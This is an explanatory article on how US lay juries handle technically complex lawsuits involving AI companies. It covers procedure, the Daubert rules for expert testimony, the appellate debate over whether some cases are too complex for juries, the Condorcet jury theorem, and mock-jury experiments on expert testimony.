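# Lay juries in technically complex disputes about AI companies

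## How a dispute about an AI company reaches a jury

A civil jury is a group of ordinary citizens who decide the disputed facts in a lawsuit. In the United States, either side can demand one in most suits for money, including those involving AI companies. Recent American juries have heard claims about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, and about injuries that plaintiffs blame on driver-assistance software and social media feeds. Most jurors in such cases have no technical training, and some already have firm opinions about the executives who testify. Lawyers and psychologists disagree about how well juries cope. That depends partly on procedure, because by the time jurors start deliberating, a judge has usually removed much of the original dispute and decided what evidence they hear and which questions they answer.

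### Who decides what

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury trial in federal civil suits "at common law", which broadly covers suits for money damages. The phrase comes from England, where courts of common law used juries and mostly awarded money, while courts of equity sat without juries and gave other relief, such as an order to carry out a trust. Federal courts merged the two systems long ago, but the right to a jury still depends on the old division. There is no such right for equitable claims, the kind that judges historically decided alone, such as breach of a charitable trust. If a suit contains both kinds of claim, the jury normally decides first, and the judge must accept its findings on any facts the claims share. The amendment does not bind state courts, but most states have their own guarantee of a jury trial.

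At trial, the judge rules on the law and the jurors find the facts. Jurors also have the duty of "applying the law to the facts as they find them", according to the Ninth Circuit's *Manual of Model Civil Jury Instructions*. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for the western states, including California, where many AI companies have their headquarters.) For example, the judge tells jurors what counts as fraud, and they decide whether an executive's emails meet the definition.

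The plaintiff usually bears the burden of proof and must show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. Some issues require stronger, "clear and convincing" proof. A defendant bears the burden on its own defences, such as that the plaintiff sued too late. A mistake about the burden can invalidate a verdict. In July 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel overturned a $40 million trade secret verdict that Comet Technologies had won against XP Power. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*, the jury was wrongly told that XP had to prove that a company could have discovered or reverse-engineered the claimed secrets by lawful means.

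### From complaint to summary judgment

Most of the claims in a lawsuit can be eliminated before trial, as happened in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over its change from a nonprofit to a business. His complaint, the document that sets out a plaintiff's claims, listed 26 in November 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that two reached trial in April 2026, and Musk himself requested the last cuts.

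A party that wants a jury must demand one within 14 days of the last pleading on the issue, under Rule 38 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (reprinted in Elias, Muller and colleagues, *Rules and Laws for Civil Actions*, 2025). A party that misses the deadline waives the right, though the judge may still order a jury trial. Companies can also avoid jury trials through arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator and appear in many consumer terms of service.

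The defendant's first chance to end the suit is a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no case even if every alleged fact were true. The judge alone decides the motion. In May 2025, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Musk's case, dismissed his claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty and let his fraud claims go forward.

Claims that survive go into discovery. Each side must hand over relevant documents, including internal company messages, and let the other side's lawyers question its witnesses under oath. Discovery is slow and expensive, and the parties may settle at any point, in which case neither a judge nor a jury decides the dispute.

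The next step is summary judgment, a ruling that ends a claim before trial because no reasonable jury could decide it the other way. The judge is not supposed to weigh the evidence or decide who is lying. The same ruling can end one claim and send another to trial, as Gonzalez Rogers's did in January 2026. She left it to a jury to decide whether Microsoft, a longtime backer of OpenAI, had knowingly helped it breach its duties to donors. But she ended a separate claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself, because Musk had shown no contract-like relationship with Microsoft and no evidence of injustice, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

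### Screening the experts

Jurors in a technical case rely on expert witnesses, and the judge decides under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence which experts they hear. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for federal judges, traces the rule's history to *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which an appeals court upheld the exclusion of polygraph evidence because the method had not won "general acceptance" among scientists. Under that test, a judge could rely largely on how many scientists in the field accepted a method.

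The Supreme Court changed the job in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a suit by families who blamed the anti-nausea drug Bendectin for birth defects. Judges, the Court held, must decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable. It gave them five factors to consider:

1. whether anyone has tested the theory or technique, or could;
2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
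3. its known or potential rate of error;
4. whether standards exist to control its use;
5. how far scientists in the field accept it.

No single factor is decisive, and judges may consider others. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting on this point, complained that the ruling would turn trial judges into "amateur scientists".

The Supreme Court developed the test in two later cases. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the plaintiff's experts blamed his lung cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs, relying partly on a study in which infant mice had developed a different cancer. The Court upheld the exclusion of the experts because the "analytical gap" between the data and their conclusion was too wide. It also told appeals courts to defer to trial judges on such rulings. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who are not scientists, in that case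 a tire analyst who had devised his own four-factor test.

*Kumho* matters for AI suits because their experts are as likely to be software engineers or economists as laboratory scientists. In *Musk v. Altman*, the defendants asked the judge to exclude four opinions of Musk's damages expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan. She addressed the motion in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She could let the jury hear his figures without agreeing with them.

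The current Rule 702 requires an expert witness to be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side offering the witness must also show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reliably applies those methods to the case. The judge only has to examine what the other side challenges.

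An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2023 added the words "more likely than not" to Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony. Many courts had left juries to weigh problems such as thin data and careless application of methods, which the rule's drafters considered a plain error. The drafters also wanted to stop experts from overstating their results, as when a cell phone analyst testified to a phone's precise location although the technology could only place it in a general area. The change in wording was slight. Marked-up text from the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces shows "opinion reflects a reliable application" replacing "has reliably applied". Lawyers still argue over whether the amendment changed much. Eighteen months after it took effect, *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony*, an article from the plaintiffs' law firm DiCello Levitt, called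 the landscape "murky" but dismissed the fear that judges had taken over the jury's role.

A judge may exclude an expert who has not done the work needed to support an opinion. In one case in the *Reference Manual*, two experts traced a man's cancer to asbestos on his father's work clothes without any information about how much asbestos the father had been exposed to at work. But a judge may not exclude an expert because the judge doubts the expert's conclusion. When a trial court excluded a fire investigator's theory that a pilot light had ignited vapors from a freshly oiled deck, the Ninth Circuit reversed, because choosing between versions of events is the jury's job. The judge also may not pick the better of two sound methods. An expert with a sufficient basis can testify without having read every study on the subject, and the other side can raise the omission in cross-examination.

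Courts apply the same test to software output. In 2021 another appeals court admitted results from STRmix, a program that estimates whether a person contributed to a mixed DNA sample, after reviewing its error rates, its testing and more than 50 peer-reviewed articles.

Courts exclude the weakest expert testimony, so jurors often have the harder task of deciding between two qualified experts who disagree and whose methods are both defensible. Sometimes the exclusion ends the case. The *Daubert* families lost at summary judgment because, without their excluded experts, they could not prove that the drug caused the defects.

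State courts follow their own rules for expert testimony, so a jury in one state may hear an expert whom a court in another would exclude. Many states have adopted *Daubert* or something close to it. New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania have kept the general acceptance test, and California applies a version of it to new scientific techniques.

### Trial, verdict and appeal

Trial opens with voir dire, in which the judge and lawyers question prospective jurors. Each side may challenge any number of them for cause, on the ground that they cannot be impartial, and may use a few peremptory challenges, which require no reason. Under Rule 48, a federal civil jury starts with six to twelve members, and its verdict must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise, so a single juror can usually block it. Some states do not require unanimity. Minnesota accepts a five-sixths vote after six hours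 of deliberation, according to the notes in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules*. California requires only three-quarters, so blocking a verdict there takes four jurors out of twelve.

The plaintiff's witnesses testify first, and the defence cross-examines them. Once a party has had its full say on an issue, the judge can grant judgment as a matter of law under Rule 50, which decides the issue against that party without the jury. The judge can do this if a reasonable jury would not have enough evidence to find for that party. The test is much the same as at summary judgment, but applied to live testimony instead of written evidence. Judges often let the jury decide first, because if the judge overturns the verdict and an appeals court disagrees, that court can restore the verdict without a second trial.

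Before closing arguments, the judge must show both sides the proposed jury instructions and hear objections. A lawyer who doesn't object then largely gives up the right to challenge the instructions on appeal. The judge also settles the verdict form, the written list of questions the jury must answer. The order of the questions can matter as much as their wording. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reported that the form in *Musk v. Altman* had eight questions. The first was whether Musk had sued in time, and the answer could make the rest unnecessary.

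Parties may also dispute the layout of the damages table given to jurors. In a securities suit against Tesla, they disagreed over whether the table should be empty or already filled in with the figures of the plaintiff's expert, according to a 2023 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. A filled table spares jurors some difficult arithmetic but puts one side's numbers in front of them.

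If the jury's answers contradict one another, the judge may send the jurors back or order a new trial. The losing side has 28 days after judgment to renew its request for judgment as a matter of law, and can also ask for a new trial. Elon Musk asked for one after a San Francisco jury found that he had defrauded Twitter's shareholders while he was buying the company. The trial judge refused but trimmed the verdict, according to Law360's *Musk Loses New Trial Bid In Twitter Investor Fraud Suit*. In November 2026 Musk asked a federal appeals court to reverse the verdict, according to The News International's *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court* (2026). Appeals courts look for legal errors, such as a wrong jury instruction, and otherwise ask only whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict.

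### When the jury only advises

When a claim carries no jury right, the judge usually decides the facts in a bench trial, without a jury. Rule 39(c) allows two alternatives. If the parties consent, the judge can normally hold a jury trial with a binding verdict. The judge can also seat an advisory jury without anyone's consent, but its verdict is not binding. After an advisory verdict, Rule 52 requires the judge to make specific findings of fact and state the legal conclusions separately, as after a bench trial. The Maine Judicial Branch writes, in notes to its own version of the rule, that an advisory verdict "may be wholly disregarded".

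When a jury is only advisory, an appeals court reviews the judge's findings and upholds them unless they are clearly erroneous. Shari Diamond, a Northwestern University law professor who studies juries, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that courts seldom use advisory juries and that their verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. She added that a jury does help make the outcome legitimate.

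*Musk v. Altman* was one of the rare cases to reach a jury. Judge Gonzalez Rogers proposed an advisory jury on liability and a separate phase for remedies, and both sides agreed (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*). The nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted their verdict and dismissed his claims, according to DW.

### What jurors have to understand

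Suits over corporate promises are usually the least technical disputes about AI companies. Jurors might have to decide whether a laboratory's founders misled a donor, or whether a carmaker exaggerated what its software could do. They mainly judge honesty, using emails, advertisements and people's memories. Such suits can still fail for reasons unrelated to honesty. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit broke up a class action by buyers who accuse Tesla of falsely claiming that its cars could drive themselves. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so because there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website.

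A language model learns by adjusting billions of numerical settings as it processes text. In copyright suits over this training data, jurors may have to decide what the company copied, how much of it the finished model can reproduce, and whether the output takes sales from the originals. The main defence is fair use. Juries can find the underlying facts, but judges decide the final legal question. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, had made fair use of books in training its models, but he left the claims over its library of pirated copies for trial. Anthropic then agreed to pay the authors $1.5 billion to settle the case before a jury heard it.

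In a trade secret case, the jury has to decide whether the information was secret and whether the rival took it or developed it independently. To do this, jurors must work out what each side's engineers knew and when. An AI company's secret may be a training method that few outsiders could evaluate, so jurors depend heavily on the experts each side has hired.

Jurors in competition suits need to understand economics more than engineering. They must decide what the market is (for example, whether a chatbot competes with a search engine), whether one company dominates it, and how prices and products would have looked without the disputed conduct. The last question is hypothetical, and economists for the two sides will answer it differently.

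Injury suits often claim a design defect, meaning that the product's design made it unreasonably dangerous. Jurors may have to compare the product with a safer one the company could have built, and decide whether the design caused this particular injury. A chatbot or social media feed would cause injury through its effect on someone's mind, so psychologists and doctors testify alongside engineers. Online companies may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields them from liability for much of what their users post, but they may still face a trial. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit turned away an early appeal by Meta in litigation over social media addiction, holding that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but gives no immunity from a lawsuit, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

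### Why other countries leave such cases to judges

Outside the United States, almost all of these disputes would go to judges, some of whom are business people rather than career lawyers. Elected business people staff France's commercial courts of first instance, and in Germany's commercial chambers two lay judges from the business world sit beside one professional. Unlike juries, these courts give written reasons that a higher court can check. They also work largely from a written file, often with an expert appointed by the court. Canada and parts of Australia keep civil juries for some kinds of case.

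England, where the American civil jury came from, has nearly abandoned it. Jury trials cost more and take longer than trials by a judge alone, and their awards are harder to predict. Parliament cut them back in 1933, and the Senior Courts Act 1981 preserves a right to a civil jury only in cases of fraud, malicious prosecution and false imprisonment. Even then, the judge can refuse a jury if the trial would need a long examination of documents or a scientific investigation that a jury could not conveniently carry out.

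## Whether a case can be too complex for a jury

English judges can refuse a jury because the evidence is too long or too scientific, but no statute gives American federal judges that power. If a party has properly demanded a jury on a claim for money damages, a federal judge who thinks the evidence is too hard for jurors needs a constitutional reason to refuse one. In the 1970s, several judges believed they had found such a reason in a Supreme Court footnote.

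### A footnote and a deadlocked jury

The footnote appears in the US Supreme Court's *Ross v. Bernhard* (1970). Shareholders of an investment company had sued its directors and brokers on the company's behalf, alleging that the brokers used their influence over the board to extract excessive fees. Courts of equity had historically heard such suits, with no right to a jury. The Court held that the shareholders could still have a jury on any issue for which the company itself could have demanded one.

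In footnote 10, the Court explained how to tell whether an issue is "legal" and therefore carries a right to a jury. A court should consider how judges treated such questions before the federal courts merged law and equity, what remedy the plaintiff wants, and "the practical abilities and limitations of juries". The Court did not elaborate on the last factor or apply it to the shareholders' claims. Although the ruling widened the right to a jury, it became the main authority for denying one.

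Judge Samuel Conti presided over *ILC Peripherals v. International Business Machines* (1978) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Memorex, which made disk drives and other equipment that plugged into IBM computers, accused IBM of using price cuts and design changes to monopolize parts of the industry. During the 96-day trial, jurors heard 87 witnesses and received more than 2,300 exhibits. They deliberated for 19 days and deadlocked. Conti then ruled for IBM himself, on the ground that no reasonable jury could have found for Memorex. He added that if an appeals court ordered a retrial, it should take place without a jury.

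Conti had felt throughout that the jurors were struggling to follow the expert witnesses, most of whom had doctorates. The foreman agreed, telling him that a qualified juror would have to be "a computer technician, a lawyer, an economist" and that "we don't know anything about that". Most of the jurors said afterwards that a judge should decide such cases.

The trial's length had also shaped the jury. The parties expected the trial to last ten months, and after hardship excuses only 29 of the 175 people called remained for 14 seats. Most of the 11 who deliberated were over 50, and only one had even limited technical education. People with demanding jobs can rarely give up most of a year, so long technical trials tend to lose the jurors best prepared to understand the evidence.

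The deadlock is harder to interpret than Conti allowed. Several jurors blamed the requirement of a unanimous verdict, and a jury can hang because some members understand the case but cannot persuade the rest. Conti's ruling on the merits is stronger evidence against the jury. If Memorex had no case, then presumably at least one juror failed to see that in 19 days. But a federal judge in Oklahoma, sitting without a jury, had made much the same mistake in 1973 by finding for Telex, another maker of IBM-compatible equipment. An appeals court reversed the antitrust judgment two years later.

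Conti's order about the jury never took effect. In *Memorex Corporation v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1980), the Ninth Circuit upheld his ruling for IBM, so there was no retrial and the court did not need to decide whether he could have held one without a jury. It did refer readers to its own decision from the previous year, which had rejected his theory.

### Two appeals courts disagree

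That earlier decision, the Ninth Circuit's *In re U.S. Financial Securities Litigation* (1979), arose from the collapse of a real estate company. Investors had filed about twenty suits against the company's insiders, accountants, underwriters and others. The trial judge estimated that whoever decided the facts would have to read more than 100,000 pages and sit for at least two years. He struck the jury demands on his own initiative. The Ninth Circuit reversed him two to one and held that the Seventh Amendment contains no complexity exception.

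The parties who wanted a judge relied partly on the history of courts of equity, which had once taken over disputes in which the accounts between two parties were too tangled for a jury. The Ninth Circuit replied that these investors were seeking damages for fraud and negligence, which juries had always decided, and that accounting evidence did not change the nature of their claims. The judges also doubted that the Supreme Court would use the *Ross* footnote to abandon almost two centuries of practice. No earlier decision had used a test based on what jurors could understand, and the Court had examined the Seventh Amendment at least five times since *Ross* without considering the question.

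The remaining argument was due process, the fair procedure that the Fifth Amendment guarantees. The Ninth Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that litigants have a right to a competent fact-finder, and said that a jury is one. In response to the *ILC* foreman, it said that most judges know no more about computers or economics than the average juror, and that lawyers have to teach the case to whoever decides it. A trial judge can also make the jury's job easier by splitting the issues into separate trials, allowing summaries of bulky records, or appointing a specialist called a master to report to the jury. If the verdict goes against the weight of the evidence, the judge can order a new trial. The court also saw no workable place to draw the line, since a rule that accounting is too hard for jurors would also rule out juries in most tax cases, and perhaps in any air-crash suit that depends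 on metallurgy.

The dissenting judge predicted "judicial chaos", but neither side had much evidence. The majority conceded that researchers had done little work on jurors' abilities. When the social psychologist Michael Saks reviewed studies of small-group decisions for a committee of federal judges, he found no data that directly applied to juries in long, complex cases.

In 1980 the Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *In re Japanese Electronic Products Antitrust Litigation*. Zenith and another American television maker alleged that Japanese competitors had conspired for at least 30 years to drive them out of the market with artificially low prices, in a scheme involving almost 100 firms. Nine years of pretrial discovery had produced millions of documents, and the trial judge expected the trial to last a year. He refused to strike the demand for a jury, and most of the defendants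 appealed.

The Third Circuit also found the historical argument unconvincing. IBM, which filed a brief supporting the defendants, had commissioned research into old English practice. The defendants' best precedent was a 1603 land dispute in which the head of the equity court thought he could read old books and deeds better than "a jury of ploughmen". The appeals judges suspected that the surviving report of that case was incomplete, and they could find no later court that had followed it. They also thought it unlikely that the Supreme Court had announced an important new rule in so short a footnote in *Ross*, though they read the footnote as leaving the question open.

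On due process, however, Chief Judge Collins Seitz sided with the defendants. Jurors are supposed to base their verdict on the evidence and the law, and they cannot do so if they don't understand them. In such a case, the Fifth Amendment right to a fair procedure conflicts with the Seventh Amendment right to a jury. Seitz thought losing the jury was the lesser harm, because federal courts already hold fair trials without one in equity and maritime cases. He also thought the judge's power to overturn verdicts did not solve the problem. A judge can use it only when a verdict has almost no evidence behind it, and a confused jury may well pick the wrong side when both sides have some evidence.

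Seitz set a high bar. It is not enough that a judge would do better. The case must be beyond a jury's ability to decide rationally, even after the judge has tried to simplify it, and the judge must make explicit findings on three things:

- the size of the case, including the length of the trial, the amount of evidence and the number of issues;
- how difficult its concepts are, as shown by the amount of expert testimony and the length of the jury instructions;
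- how hard it is to separate one issue from another.

In dissent, Judge John Gibbons argued that the courts had created the complexity themselves. Modern procedure lets parties combine many claims in one trial, but the Constitution does not require it. If the combined case is too complex for one jury, he wrote, the court should divide it among several. He also feared that judges would be more willing to deny a jury trial when they disliked the law the plaintiff was trying to enforce.

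Both appeals courts rejected the argument from history, and neither relied on the footnote. They disagreed about whether a jury can understand a case so poorly that a judge would decide it more rationally. This is a factual question, and neither court had good evidence on it.

The Supreme Court declined to review *U.S. Financial*, and the Ninth Circuit's rule still stands. In *Granfinanciera v. Nordberg* (1989), the Supreme Court read the *Ross* footnote much more narrowly, as apparently concerning when Congress may send disputes to agencies or specialized courts. The Third Circuit has not overruled its exception, but trial judges appear to have almost never used it. The exception went untested even in the television case, because the trial judge granted summary judgment to the defendants and the Third Circuit upheld that result in 1986, after the case had gone to the Supreme Court. The Ninth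 Circuit's rule binds the federal courts in California, where many AI companies are sued, so a defendant there cannot avoid a jury trial just because the evidence is difficult.

### Giving one question to the judge

In patent cases the Supreme Court took a narrower approach. Herbert Markman had patented a system that used bar codes to track clothes through a dry cleaner's shop, and he sued Westview over a similar product. Westview's system tracked invoices but not garments, so the dispute depended partly on what "inventory" meant in the patent. After hearing an expert on the patent's language, a jury found for Markman. The trial judge overturned the verdict because he read "inventory" to include the clothes themselves.

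In *Markman v. Westview Instruments, Inc.* (1996), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that judges, not juries, interpret a patent's claims, the passages that define what the inventor owns. Judges usually interpreted written documents in 1791, when the Seventh Amendment took effect, but patents then had no such claims. History therefore didn't settle the matter, so the Court relied on its own precedents and practical considerations. It reasoned that judges have more practice interpreting documents and are better placed to see whether an expert's definition fits the patent as a whole. A patent should also mean the same thing in every lawsuit, which is harder to achieve if each jury interprets it afresh.

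This reasoning resembles the third factor in the *Ross* footnote, but it takes only one kind of question from the jury, whereas a complexity exception would take an entire case because that case was hard. Under *Markman*, the judge decides what the patent's words mean in every patent jury case, easy or hard, so no judge has to assess whether particular jurors are capable of deciding it. The jury still decides whether the defendant's product fits those words, though the judge's reading sometimes leaves little to decide, as it did in *Markman* itself. The Court later divided the copyright defence of fair use in a similar way in *Google v. Oracle*.

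### Whether a group beats an individual

The Ninth Circuit refused to accept that "a single judge is brighter than the jurors collectively functioning together". The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known mathematical argument for the court's position in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people choose by majority vote between two answers, one of them right. Each has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't change the chance that another person makes one. If *p* is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. If *p* is below one half, that chance falls toward zero as the group grows, so the best jury is a single person.

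Take nine jurors who are each right with probability 0.6. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

C(9, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(9 − *k*)

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of nine. This comes to 25.1% for five jurors, 25.1% for six, 16.1% for seven, 6.0% for eight and 1.0% for all nine. Any of those outcomes gives the right majority, so the jury is right about 73% of the time. A judge working alone would have to beat 73% to be the better choice. If each juror is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only about 27% of the time, and the parties would do better to pick one juror at random.

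Real jurors' errors are not independent, because they all watch the same trial. The philosophers Dietrich and List revised the Condorcet jury theorem to allow for this in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In their version, jurors' votes depend on the facts only through the evidence. A larger jury is better at interpreting the evidence but can't correct for misleading evidence, so as the jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

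A made-up example shows how a majority becomes less reliable when the same expert misleads all the jurors. Suppose that in two thirds of cases the experts explain the case well, and each juror is right with probability 0.8. In the other third, a persuasive expert misleads the jurors, and the probability falls to 0.2. The average juror is still right 60% of the time, but a majority of nine is right only 66% of the time, compared with 73% if each juror were independently right 60% of the time in every case. Adding more jurors could not raise the majority's accuracy above 67%.

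Prejudice causes the same kind of problem. If most jurors arrive disliking an executive, they will tend to err together in cases where the executive is in the right, and adding more people who share the dislike makes the majority more likely to be wrong. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a tension between the theorem's two assumptions. To treat the votes as independent, we have to hold fixed everything that influences all the jurors, such as the experts and the news coverage. But once those are fixed, the typical juror will be more likely to be wrong than right in some cases.

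Condorcet's voters also never talk to one another. Deliberation makes jurors less independent, but it may make them more accurate, since a juror who noticed a flaw in an expert's testimony can point it out to the rest. *Supplement to Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) gives an example with invented figures, in which the typical voter is more likely right than wrong on 30% of problems before discussion and on 70% after it. Discussion could also make jurors less accurate, if a confident juror talks the others out of a correct view.

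If nine jurors, each with a 0.6 chance of being right, voted in secret without speaking to each other, they would all agree only about 1% of the time, and when they did they would be right about 97% of the time. But actual juries usually become unanimous by persuading their doubters or wearing them down, so their verdicts carry less weight than nine separate opinions would. Requiring unanimity does force a majority to answer objections that it could otherwise outvote.

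### Jurors, judges and specialists

The theorem treats jurors as interchangeable, whereas defenders of the jury value their differences. A jury of nine may include a bookkeeper who can read a balance sheet and a nurse who has seen how a device fails in use. But many people with useful knowledge never serve. The *ILC* court excused most of its candidates for hardship, and critics complain that lawyers use their peremptory challenges to remove the best-educated of those who remain.

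Another defence of juries is that many of the questions in these trials have no technical answer. An engineer can estimate how often a product will fail, but whether the company took reasonable care depends on what risks the community will accept. Gibbons called the jury "a sort of ad hoc parliament" that makes the courts' penalties acceptable to the public. Seitz answered in the Third Circuit that jurors can apply the community's values to a case only if they understand it. Otherwise their verdict is arbitrary, however representative they are. This reply is strong when the facts are obscure, but weaker when the experts largely agree on them and the parties are arguing about what the company should have done.

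Jurors are also outsiders. They serve once, have no career in the industry to protect and are hard to lobby. That matters in a field as small as frontier AI, where many of the people who understand a training method have worked for one of the companies in the dispute or a rival. But jurors who can't follow the evidence have to rely on the experts the parties hired, so people from the industry may still influence the verdict.

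Seitz made the fullest argument for having judges decide complex cases. A long trial does not disrupt a judge's life as it does a juror's. Judges are used to sorting evidence by issue and questioning experts, and if they become confused while deciding, they can reopen the trial. They must also write down their findings, which makes it harder to skip a difficult point. Even when there is a jury, the judge has to understand the case to rule on motions and evidence. The weakness of this argument is that nobody in the room can correct a single judge's blind spot, and appeals courts usually defer to a trial judge's view of the facts.

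Special juries are an old compromise. In the eighteenth century Lord Mansfield, the English chief justice, relied on juries of London merchants who knew the customs of their trade. Parliament abolished most special juries in 1949 and the last, for commercial cases in the City of London, in 1971. New York had "blue ribbon" juries, for which officials picked people they considered better qualified than ordinary jurors. In *Fay v. New York* (1947) the Supreme Court upheld these juries by five votes to four, over the objection that they left out manual workers. New York abolished them in 1965, and since 1968 federal law has called for random selection from a fair cross-section of the community. Delaware law provides for special juries in complex civil cases.

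A jury of graduates would probably understand expert testimony better. It would also be richer than the surrounding community and more likely to include people who work for large companies or own shares in them, which would give the losing side reason to complain.

Panels of experts would go further and leave the decision to people who already know the subject, who could spot a bad method that a jury or judge might miss. But specialists can share a mistake as easily as jurors can, particularly if they trained in the same few places. In a federal damages suit, the Seventh Amendment also rules out expert panels unless both sides give up their right to a jury. A judge can instead appoint a neutral expert to testify alongside the parties' experts. Jurors then get an explanation from someone neither side hired, though they may simply adopt that expert's opinion as their verdict.

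## Experiments on how lay people weigh technical testimony

When the Ninth and Third Circuits disagreed about complex cases, neither court had much evidence on what jurors do with testimony they can't follow. Psychologists have since gathered some using mock juries, in which research participants judge a simulated case. Researchers can show the same trial to randomly chosen groups and change one detail, such as how plainly an expert speaks, to see whether the verdict changes, which they can't do with a real trial.

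### When jurors cannot follow the expert

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested whether an expert's credentials matter more when the testimony is hard to follow. They recruited 54 adults around Princeton, New Jersey, through newspaper advertisements and flyers in a retirement community. The participants watched a one-hour video in which a worker blamed his cancer on PCBs, the industrial chemicals in the *Joiner* case. The company admitted he had been exposed to PCBs at work, so the only question was whether they had caused his illness. Two professors, one for each side, gave all the evidence on that question.

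The researchers varied the language and credentials of the plaintiff's expert. He either used technical terms such as "hepatomegaly" or talked about liver disease. Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions of his testimony conveyed the same information. He had either degrees from prestigious universities, 45 published articles and the editorship of a journal, or degrees from obscure colleges and far fewer publications. The defence expert always had impressive credentials and used difficult language.

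| Plaintiff's expert | Votes for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials helped the expert who used jargon but not the one who spoke plainly. In the plain version, the expert with modest credentials appeared to do better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

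Cooper and colleagues had predicted this from research on persuasion. People who are able and motivated to think an argument through tend to judge it on its quality (central or systematic processing). Others rely on shortcuts, such as the speaker's status (peripheral or heuristic processing). In a 1981 experiment, participants heard a case for compulsory final exams that supposedly came from either a national commission on higher education or a high school class. Those with little at stake were persuaded by the more prestigious source, while those with more at stake were persuaded by the better arguments. Cooper and colleagues assumed that jurors want to get the verdict right, and therefore that they use shortcuts because the testimony is difficult rather than because they don't care.

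Relying on credentials makes some sense, since a widely published scientist is probably right more often than an obscure one. But credentials don't show whether a particular argument is sound, and both sides in a big case can afford distinguished experts. Few jurors could check the technical reasoning of a witness such as Stuart Russell, the computer scientist and textbook author who testified in *Musk v. Altman*.

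The percentages are weaker evidence for this theory than they appear, because each version of the trial had only 12 to 16 viewers. Cooper and colleagues call the gap between 91% and 64% highly significant, but their group sizes imply 11 people out of 12 against 10 out of 16. By a standard exact test, chance would produce a gap that large about 18% of the time. The probability estimates are stronger evidence because they differed more between groups.

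Participants in every group averaged about 7 out of 10 on a true-or-false quiz, so the experiment also did not show directly that jargon reduced understanding. The theory also does not explain why the distinguished expert did worse when he spoke plainly. The researchers speculated that viewers expected an eminent scientist to sound like one. The video had no cross-examination, and participants voted without deliberating, so nobody could point out that they were relying on the expert's credentials.

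### What jurors made of DNA evidence

*Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment that came much closer to a real trial. The 480 participants had answered summonses for jury duty in Wilmington, Delaware, but the court did not need them that day. They were divided into 60 juries of eight and watched a 70-minute video filmed in a courtroom with an actual judge and practicing lawyers. Each jury then deliberated until it agreed or deadlocked.

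In the case, a bank robber had discarded a sweatshirt with two hairs in the hood, and the mitochondrial DNA in those hairs matched the defendant's. Most participants had never heard of mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child and is shared by everyone in the same maternal line. It can narrow the list of suspects but cannot identify one person, which ordinary DNA from the cell nucleus nearly can.

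The jurors learned the basic biology well. Before deliberating, 89% knew that nuclear DNA was better at proving identity. The case also included a deliberate false lead, a half-brother who shared the defendant's father but not his mother. Neither the experts nor the lawyers explained that he could not have been the source of the hairs, but after deliberation 90% of jurors had worked it out. This is better evidence of understanding than a memory quiz, because jurors had to apply what the experts had taught them.

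Jurors had more trouble with heteroplasmy, a condition in which one person carries two slightly different versions of mitochondrial DNA. Because of it, the FBI does not rule out a suspect whose DNA differs from the sample at a single point, so any estimate of how many men could have left the hairs has to include near matches. The prosecutor told the jury to ignore the issue because the defendant did not have heteroplasmy, which was true but irrelevant. About two thirds of jurors gave the right answer on a questionnaire afterwards, but in the transcripts, jurors on several panels repeated the prosecutor's mistake.

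Deliberation slightly raised the average score on eight factual questions, from 5.6 to 5.8, and the share of jurors who knew that mitochondrial DNA does not come from both parents rose from 84% to 89%. Education affected scores more than deliberation did. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, notes that the jurors with the least schooling gained the most from discussion. The transcripts may explain why, since they show jurors who remembered that mitochondrial DNA comes from the mother explaining this to the rest. Some juries spread a mistake about heteroplasmy in the same way.

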